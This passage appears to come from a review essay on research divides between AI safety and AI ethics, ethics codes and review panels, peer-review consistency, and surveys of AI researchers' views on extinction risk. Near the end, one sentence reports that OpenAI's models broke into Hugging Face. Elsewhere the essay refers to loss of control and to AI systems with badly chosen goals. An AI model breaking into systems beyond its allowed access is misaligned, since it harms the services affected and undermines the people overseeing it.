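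Birhane and colleagues had no category for catastrophic risk, so their table doesn't show that papers on it became rarer. A paper on superintelligence would probably count as abstract, but so would a mathematical definition of fairness. They also criticized much fairness research. Many papers used data on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will offend again. Most of these aimed to make the predictions fairer but didn't examine why police arrest some groups more often, or whether a better program would help the people it scores.

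Other counts have the same gap. *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (2023) sorted 164 papers from AIES, FAccT and two conferences on how people use computers. Governance came up in 94, fairness in 71 and security in 10, and no theme was specific to catastrophic risk. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) had a category for long-term impact and found that fairness and machine learning dominated. But Prunkl and Whittlestone had pointed out that "long-term" could refer to lasting inequality as easily as to superintelligence.

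### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They started with 102,329 papers and searched them for 114 keywords on safety and 102 on ethics. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, which left 6,442, including 535 from AIES and 814 from FAccT. Classified by keyword, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics and 609 (9.5%) covered both.

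They reported that, among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Choosing co-authors at random would produce a much lower figure. Among only the purely safety and purely ethics authors, about half of collaborations would then have stayed within one field.

The 83.1% figure needs careful interpretation, however, because 51% of these authors were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also gave separate percentages for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%), which fit the overall figure exactly if every collaboration counted was between members of just two groups. The calculation therefore seems to have either left out the 2,328 mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. Either way, the figure provides little information about the people most likely to connect the fields.

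Roytburg and Miller also concluded that the safety and ethics fields depend on a few people to connect them. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and found that 58.0% of these chains passed through the best-connected 1% of authors. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general.

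Their results on distance are similar. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels. The share was slightly lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%. Within seven steps, the gap between the fields was no longer statistically significant.

The keywords are another weakness. The safety list includes "existential risk" and "shutdown problem", but also "explainability", "testing" and "validation". A paper on explaining loan decisions could count as safety, and a study of biased hiring that mentions validation could count as mixed. Human readers agreed with the language model's judgments of relevance in over 90% of cases, but Roytburg and Miller reported no such check on the labels "safety", "ethics" and "mixed". They did find a divide by their own definitions, but those definitions don't separate catastrophic risk from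 everything else.

### Whether a shared venue produced shared work

Individual papers suggest that it sometimes did. In 2019 AIES accepted "Legible Normativity for AI Alignment", a paper on how AI systems might learn a society's rules (AIES, *Accepted Papers (oral presentation + poster)*). Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who works on alignment, wrote it with Mckane Andrus and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. A year later the conference accepted a paper on harms to people affected by AI in fields such as surveillance and healthcare. Thomas Gilbert of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley centre for AI safety, co-wrote it, and CHAI announced it in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper is another example, since it aimed to help the two groups understand each other.

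The timetable of the first conference supports the opposite view, that the groups merely met in the same building. Carey spoke in a session on value alignment, followed by a discussion among its authors. The session on bias and fairness came next, with its own authors and discussion. The two groups did share a poster session that morning, where they could talk. Sharing a vocabulary was difficult even among people working on ethics. *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption* (2023) noted that machine learning researchers and specialists in AI ethics understood "fairness" differently.

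The large studies don't show which of these views is right. Roytburg and Miller combined all twelve conferences, so readers can't tell whether mixed papers were more common at AIES than elsewhere. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics, but took all the ethics papers from AIES and FAccT, so it counts a paper like Carey's as ethics because of where he published it. It also notes that new safety research often appears first as preprints and blog posts. If safety researchers were writing more with ethicists but publishing the results online, a count of conference papers would not include that work.

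Even a high share of mixed papers at AIES wouldn't show that the conference had caused them. Researchers who already worked across both fields had the most reason to submit there, and Roytburg and Miller's data begin two years after AIES did, so there is no earlier period for comparison. A better test would follow authors whose submissions were narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected. If the accepted authors later wrote more often with people from the other field, the conference probably contributed. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* includes 833 AIES papers, only a little over 100 a year, so researchers would probably need to combine several years to detect anything but a large effect.

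## Experiments on codes, prompts and review panels

As with AIES, testing whether ethics codes and reviews change what researchers do requires comparing people who encountered them with people who didn't. A randomised experiment in 2018 found no sign that seeing ACM's code of ethics changed software developers' choices. Over half of the researchers surveyed after an ethics review at Stanford said the review had influenced their project, but that evaluation had no comparison group.

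### Showing developers ACM's code

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 American professionals, most of them over 40. All participants imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on ACM's code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text.

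Participants then considered 11 dilemmas, mostly based on questions that developers had posted online. The dilemmas covered subjects such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. For each, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less whenever the software detected an official test.

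The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. In the Volkswagen-like case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't. Some participants may have skimmed the code, but the result for students stayed the same when McNamara and colleagues excluded the two who had neither opened the full text nor spent 30 seconds on the company's page.

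The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. If half of the professionals in the control group chose a certain action, the code would have had to change that share by about 26 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first action, compared with 50% of the control group. With 22 comparisons, at least one gap that large could easily appear by chance, and among students the two shares were nearly equal (45% and 47%).

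The control group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics. It asked people soon after reading what they would do, so it could have missed slower effects that a code might have, for instance through teaching. Several earlier experiments outside software found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, but others found no difference.

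McNamara and colleagues did find one difference among the students: none of the 19 who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. This suggests that a memorable case may influence people more than a general principle does. But the experiment didn't randomly assign which students knew about Volkswagen, and those who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

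### A review before the money arrives

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review tries to reach researchers while they can still change their plans. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, described its first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals to a university programme that funds AI research. The process had five steps:

1. Applicants added a statement, usually about a page, to their proposal. They described the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and then explained how the design of the project would reduce them.
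2. The funding programme assessed the proposals' merit and forwarded the ones it wanted to fund.
3. At least two professors read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different one. They wrote comments and scored their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel met to discuss the hardest cases.
4. The panel recommended some projects immediately and asked the other applicants to respond, more than once if necessary.
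5. The panel sent its recommendation to the programme, which made the final decision and released the money.

All six applicants for large grants and 10 of the 35 applicants for small ones had to respond. The panel eventually supported every project, although at least one member had wanted to veto several.

The table shows how many of the 35 small proposals involved each of the most common concerns. The panel's column counts only concerns that applicants had not raised themselves.

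| Concern | Raised by applicants | Added by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data or participants | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for the university's ethics board, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Involving affected people in design and use | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society as a whole | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

In 26 of the 35 proposals, panellists found at least one risk that was missing from the applicants' statements. The panel's demands varied in strength. It asked a team building AI tutors how they would avoid replacing teachers, and the team committed to designing the system for use with a teacher in the room. Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. The panel asked for specific protections in the design, and eventually accepted a promise to explain the system's privacy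 features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project.

Of the projects reviewed, one on analysing satellite images came closest to raising concerns about large-scale misuse. The applicants acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use their models for mass surveillance, but argued that such governments could already build their own. The panel pointed out that acknowledging the danger would not prevent it and suggested further steps, but did not require the applicants to reply.

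### What applicants said had changed

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the 35 lead researchers of the small projects, and 23 responded. Of those, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. The Stanford Ethics and Society Review gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for this figure, which is wide because so few people answered. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, though 37% of those the panel hadn't asked for a response would do so only if required.

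The interviews were less encouraging, with only four of the 16 interviewees able to name a concrete change. One had considered reorganising their whole project around privacy, and another had changed how theirs dealt with privacy and misuse. Six more expected the review to affect their work later. One of the others thought the review might have helped but had already collected the data, which supports holding reviews early.

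Self-reports like these are weak evidence. "Influenced" could mean anything from a new research question to a reworded paragraph. Grant recipients may want to be polite about a process their funder requires, even to outside interviewers. Bernstein and colleagues didn't know what applicants had thought or planned beforehand, and some of them had applied partly because of the review. Without a similar group that skipped the review, nobody can tell which changes would have happened anyway.

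Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that the review had since grown to cover over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million. Deliberate misuse came up in 61% of projects, second to bias at 80%. These figures measure what people discussed, not whether any project became safer.

One case in the letter involved a planned program to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. Examples in the review's instructions helped the researchers see that someone could use it to design poisons. Applicants in the first year had asked for more such examples. The researchers promised to state the program's proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel encouraged stronger measures, and the researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, but found the existing guidance inadequate. The review then began to develop its own guidance on misuse of AI in biomedicine.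 The letter doesn't report what the team finally built or released.

### What authors change after an ethics flag

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* found 446 later versions of ICLR submissions and compared each with the original. Reviewers had flagged the original submissions for ethical concerns, and the conference had rejected them or their authors had withdrawn them.

In 217 cases (49%), the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In 153 (34%), they had mainly changed how they described it, for instance by adding a paragraph on limitations. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 (17%), for instance by adding a safety evaluation, removing identifying details or restricting access to data.

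The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, and then left them out of the next version. This is a good reason to distrust unchecked promises, including those in the Stanford survey. Only three of the 25 authors invited to an interview took part. One of them, who compared peer review to a "coin flip", had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially the same.

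The 17% figure could understate or overstate the flags' effect. It leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. Some flags were probably mistaken, so those authors had nothing to fix. If as many of ICLR's flags were mistaken as NeurIPS's in 2021 (about 35%), and every change answered a valid flag, the share would rise to about 26%. But authors revise rejected papers for many reasons, and some of the 76 might have added the same evaluation without a flag. The study had no comparison group of unflagged papers.

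### How often two committees agree

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014 and 2021, its programme chairs randomly chose about 10% of submissions and gave each to two independent committees. The 2021 committees didn't know about the experiment. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

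| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted (including withdrawals) | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35% |

The two committees disagreed on 23% of papers in 2021, but most of their agreement was on rejections. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A simple model reproduces these results almost exactly. Suppose both committees always reject the same 54% of papers and each flips a coin for every one of the other 46%, or about 406 papers. They would then both accept about 101 papers and disagree on 203. Real papers surely vary more, but the model shows that an overall disagreement rate of 23% is compatible with a rate of 50% among borderline papers.

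By analogy, a borderline ethical judgement might be close to a coin flip. If a paper included a working attack on power grid software, and each committee had a 50% chance of asking the authors to remove it, two committees would disagree half the time. Authors who refused to change anything could try another conference, and after three attempts they would have an 87.5% chance of having found at least one committee that didn't ask.

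The analogy is imperfect because the committees in the experiments were choosing papers for a competitive conference, whereas ethics reviewers compare each paper with a code and could approve all of them. Specialist reviewers might also agree more than technical reviewers do, or they might agree less because they come from different disciplines. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. Ethics reviewers might likewise agree more easily on gross violations than on borderline cases.

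In the 2021 experiment, one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an average overlap of less than one paper, so the flagging was not purely random. But a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other. These figures measure agreement on which papers to flag, not whether ethics reviewers would have reached the same verdict on them.

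A second committee could help if either committee could send a paper to ethics review. If each has an independent 50% chance of noticing a serious danger, at least one would notice it 75% of the time, though there would also be more false alarms. But Cortes and Lawrence warned that consistent decisions can still be wrong, as when two committees both favour papers with long lists of references. Two ethics committees without anyone who understands biological weapons could likewise both approve a dangerous paper.

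### A language model that checks the checklist

In 2024, NeurIPS also tried using a language model to check authors' answers to the paper checklist. Authors volunteered 234 papers for the experiment, described in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024). In a survey afterwards, over 70% of respondents found the assistant useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or checklist answers. The most frequent complaints were inaccuracy (20 of 52) and excessive strictness (14 of 52).

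The volunteers' papers made up only about 1.3% of that year's submissions, and the volunteers were probably more interested in the checklist than most authors. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledged that they could not definitively credit the assistant with the improvements they saw. An earlier study, *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), examined whether language models could answer the checklist's 18 closed questions correctly for 15 NeurIPS papers. Even an accurate assistant could have no effect on the research, because an author who hasn't considered misuse can pass its check by adding a sentence. The ICLR results suggest that many would do only that.

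### A trial for research with dangerous uses

None of these studies measured an effect on catastrophic risk or tested whether a code, prompt or review makes research with dangerous uses safer. McNamara and colleagues used dilemmas about ordinary software work. The Stanford team's toxicity program is a single case with no comparison, and the main ICLR result combines all kinds of ethical concerns.

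A trial could measure the precautions researchers take, since catastrophes are too rare to count. Several funders could run it together on projects that might produce dangerous capabilities, such as AI agents that find security weaknesses or models that design molecules. They would randomly assign research groups to receive either the usual ethics review or the same review plus a prompt with worked examples of misuse and loss of control, and a meeting with a specialist in the relevant danger before the work began. Assigning whole groups would reduce the chance that researchers who received the prompt shared it with colleagues who were not meant to see it.

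Two years later, assessors who didn't know which groups had received the additions would examine the papers, code and models. They would follow a list fixed in advance, for example:

- whether the team had tested for the dangerous capability before release;
- whether it had restricted access to the model or withheld working attacks;
- whether it had dropped or redesigned a risky experiment.

The usual review could still stop a project in either group, so nobody would lose existing protection. The funders would also need to keep some of the assessors' findings private, since a public list of unprotected dangerous models would help people who want to misuse them.

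The trial would need about 200 projects. If 17% of teams took substantial precautions after the usual review, as in the ICLR study, around 100 projects in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 34%. Assigning whole research groups would raise the number somewhat. Stanford alone would take about ten years to supply 200 projects, because its review has handled roughly 20 proposals a year that raised misuse. Detecting a smaller effect would require many more projects. Cutting the risk from 34% to 30%, for example, might still be worthwhile for a very large harm, but a trial of this size would probably not detect it.

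## Surveys of AI researchers on risk and on the rules

Surveys can reach the thousands of researchers who never sat on a panel or helped draft a code. In the longest-running series, the median respondent in December 2024 gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad, and 72% wanted more safety research. In another survey from the same year, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. Most invited researchers don't reply, and small changes in wording can alter the results considerably.

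### How authors felt about impact statements

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, asked researchers about the broader impact statements that NeurIPS required that year. They circulated an anonymous online questionnaire through email lists, Slack channels and social media. Fifty people replied, about 37 of whom had submitted a paper to the conference. Most were academics, and a third were graduate students.

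Of those who had submitted, 84% wrote the statement with their co-authors and without outside help. Over 75% believed that nobody considered the statements, and almost 90% thought it was unclear how reviewers would judge them. Even so, 43% were confident or very confident that their own statement was adequate, perhaps because they didn't expect anyone to enforce a standard.

Of the respondents, 44% agreed that "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement and 56% disagreed. Postdoctoral and mid-career researchers were more favourable than students and senior researchers. Some respondents felt unqualified to predict effects on society, and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued having to think about the consequences of their work.

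The 50 respondents weren't a random sample, since people with strong feelings about a new rule are probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share of opponents could plausibly have been anywhere from 42% to 70%. The survey is therefore better evidence of what researchers objected to than of how many objected. When asked what would have helped, 92% wanted example statements, which fits the wish for guidance that NeurIPS cited when it introduced the checklist.

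### Trust in scientific organisations

A larger survey took place in September and October 2019, before NeurIPS had such a rule. All 524 respondents had had papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML. They reported high trust in scientific and international organisations to manage AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in armed forces, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. Most thought machine learning institutions should review research for possible harm before publication, and most wanted the field to prioritise safety research more.

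The respondents were partly judging themselves, because researchers like them run the scientific organisations and do the reviewing. In 2019 those organisations had asked very little of them. Supporting review in principle takes no effort, whereas many of the complaints Abuhamad and Rheault collected came from people who had just had to write a statement. The two samples are too different to show that support fell after NeurIPS introduced its rule, but the earlier answers suggest that the conference wasn't imposing an idea most of its authors rejected.

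### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest survey, which took place in December 2024, though the results only came out in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six venues, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

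AI Impacts has asked about the worst outcomes in two main ways. For the first question, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, will exist at some point. They divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Manifold's prediction market page *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) reproduces this question. For the second question, respondents don't have to assume that HLMI will exist. They give the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

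| Year of survey | Respondents | Median chance of the worst outcomes | Question | Year by which HLMI is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | "Extremely bad" | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | "Extremely bad" | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | Extinction or disempowerment | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | Extinction or disempowerment | 2042 |

Respondents in 2024 disagreed widely about the risk of extinction and the pace of AI development. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the extinction question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%. Most respondents (72%) wanted more safety research, or much more. When asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

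The 2016 edition included a question about the intelligence explosion, which AAAI's first panel had doubted seven years earlier. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29% of respondents thought the argument for it was likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about even odds, and 50% gave it a 40% chance or less.

Before the AI Impacts series, Müller and Bostrom (2016) found in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that experts put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome for humanity at about one in three. This is much higher than 5%, but "bad" could include harms far short of extinction.

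### How a median can double

In January 2024, many news headlines about the previous year's survey claimed that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* mistakenly called the 5% median a mean. The mean was 16.2%, according to Kauk (2026) in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

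Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, but the mean is 16.2% because the 60% answer raises it. The real answers were similarly spread out, and reporting only the median or the mean hides that disagreement. Kauk found that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

The median on the extinction question doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% until just over half of respondents answer 10% or higher, then jump to 10%. In 2023 the share who answered 10% or higher was between about 41% and 51%, depending on the version of the question, and in 2024 it was 51% for all versions combined. The median could therefore have doubled even if fewer than one respondent in ten changed their mind. Researchers probably did become more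 worried, but by less than the doubled median suggests.

### Wording

AI Impacts showed each respondent only one version of the extinction question. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for the general question, 5% for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, and 10% when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI systems. Extinction from one cause cannot be more likely than extinction from all causes combined, but these medians came from different groups, so no individual had to contradict themselves. Describing a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. As with the change over time, however, the medians make the difference between the groups look larger than it is.

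AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the result by noting that every respondent also answered the question about "extremely bad" outcomes. Across four different wordings, the median researcher put the risk at either 5% or 10%. This is a reasonable reply to the suspicion that one badly worded question produced the whole finding, but it doesn't show which of the two figures is better, and the difference is large for a risk to all of humanity.

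The answers to the two main questions don't have to match. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a post on a forum where people often discuss catastrophic risk, suggested that some respondents might think severe disempowerment would be good. Someone who hopes wise machines will take over could give a high probability on the extinction question and a low one for "extremely bad" outcomes.

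The wording of the forecasts mattered even more. In 2024 respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2042. They didn't give a 50% chance of machines being able to take over every occupation until 2098. Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and according to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why it is so large. If researchers' forecasts shift by half a century when the question changes from tasks to jobs, their probabilities of extinction probably aren't precise either.

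Definitions of catastrophe vary too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They thought 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if society carried on as usual. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and a single hurricane can cause a loss that large, so these figures aren't comparable with estimates of the chance of extinction.

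### Who answers

About 15% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2023 responded, and 10% did in 2024. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

Suppose, for example, that AI Impacts invites 1,000 researchers, 340 of whom would give at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. If 15% of these 340 reply, but only 7.5% of the other 660, AI Impacts gets answers from 51 worried researchers and about 50 others. As in 2024, the response rate is 10% and about half the answers are 10% or higher, yet only about a third of the invited researchers hold that view. If the less worried researchers were twice as likely to reply instead, the same survey results would mean that the true share was about two thirds.

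AI Impacts looked for this kind of bias in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes some distortions less likely but doesn't rule out the one in the example, because nobody knows the opinions of the people who didn't answer. Two researchers at the same university with similar careers may differ greatly in how much they worry about extinction.

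The 2024 sample also probably included too few people from the companies building the most capable models, since those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from. Interviews can't easily fill this gap. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described videos of twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and another at 10% or more. The organisation that made the videos acknowledged that it had found people through its own contacts and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to take part.

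Some researchers have used language models as stand-ins for human respondents, which would avoid low response rates. Kauk asked 241 models the general extinction question, and their median answer was 10%. The models may have learned the human figure from published surveys, so their answer isn't independent support for it. Their answers also varied far less than researchers' do, so they would be a poor guide to how divided the field is.

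### What researchers worry about most

University College London (UCL) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) noted that reasoning models were not yet available then. Responsible AI UK's summary of the results, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that 3% named existential risk in an open question about what worried them most. The most common answer was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

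Responsible AI UK presented this as a correction to media hype about extinction, but its headline went too far in suggesting that researchers weren't concerned about extinction. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening. The answers also varied so much that only about one in nine respondents named the most common worry. Some who wrote "malicious use" may have been thinking of catastrophes, such as terrorists using AI to make a virus.

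The two surveys agree better on the order of concerns. In the 2024 AI Impacts edition, respondents rated a list of scenarios for the next thirty years. These are the shares who thought each deserved substantial or extreme concern:

- easier spread of false information, such as deepfakes: 83%;
- large-scale manipulation of public opinion: 77%;
- dangerous groups gaining powerful tools, such as engineered viruses: between 69% and 72%, as for authoritarian control and growing inequality;
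- a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals: 46%.

In one survey, respondents could express concern about as many scenarios as they liked, whereas UCL respondents were asked for their main worry. This explains much of the difference between 46% and 3%. In both surveys, more researchers worried about what people might do with AI than about losing control of it.

A small poll in October 2026 is more recent than either survey, and came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that the news site Cybernews had polled 103 researchers, and that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which probably describes the same poll, reported that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. Both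 figures can be correct if the first leaves out people who wanted to stop development. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about nine points on such figures, so the poll can't show whether opinion has changed since 2024.

### Respondents compared with their societies

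The table sets some official texts beside the closest survey results.

| Official text | Closest survey result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2009: large-scale loss of control is doubtful, and one group wanted to tell the public so | 2016: median of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome | Respondents also thought it unlikely, but 5% is hardly reassuring |
| NeurIPS code of ethics, 2023: no entry on loss of control | 2024: 46% see badly chosen goals in a powerful system as a substantial or extreme concern | The code leaves out a concern of nearly half the respondents |
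| ACM's policy council, 2023: high-risk generative systems need a clear consensus that benefits outweigh harms | 2024: 34% prefer slower progress and 34% faster | Too different to compare |
| AAAI panel's ethics and safety chapter, 2025: loss of control is "the obvious consequence" of making machines more capable than people | 2024: median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment | The chapter is more alarming than the median answer |

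The last comparison is imperfect because Conitzer and Russell, who chaired the chapter, were describing what would follow if machines became more capable than people, while the respondents' 10% also allows for the possibility that this never happens. A person who thinks such machines fairly unlikely could accept the chapter's argument and still answer 10%. People might also lose control of AI temporarily, which wouldn't count as permanent disempowerment.

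The NeurIPS code omits loss of control, but it matches researchers' priorities better than that omission suggests. It covers deception, surveillance and discrimination, and survey respondents were most concerned about false information and manipulation. The code's writers also had to produce rules that an author could follow. Many researchers might want more work on controlling advanced AI without wanting every paper on image recognition to discuss it. AI Impacts' question about safety research doesn't show whether they would support requiring that discussion, and AAAI's survey of 475 people reported no figure on loss of control.

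It is also unclear whether any society's statement has changed researchers' minds. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% both before the Asilomar principles appeared and five years after. AAAI's 2025 report can't have caused the rise to 10% on the extinction question, because the rise came first. AI systems also improved greatly over the same period, and that alone could have changed opinions. AI Impacts could test the effect of a statement by showing one to a random half of its next respondents before asking them about extinction.
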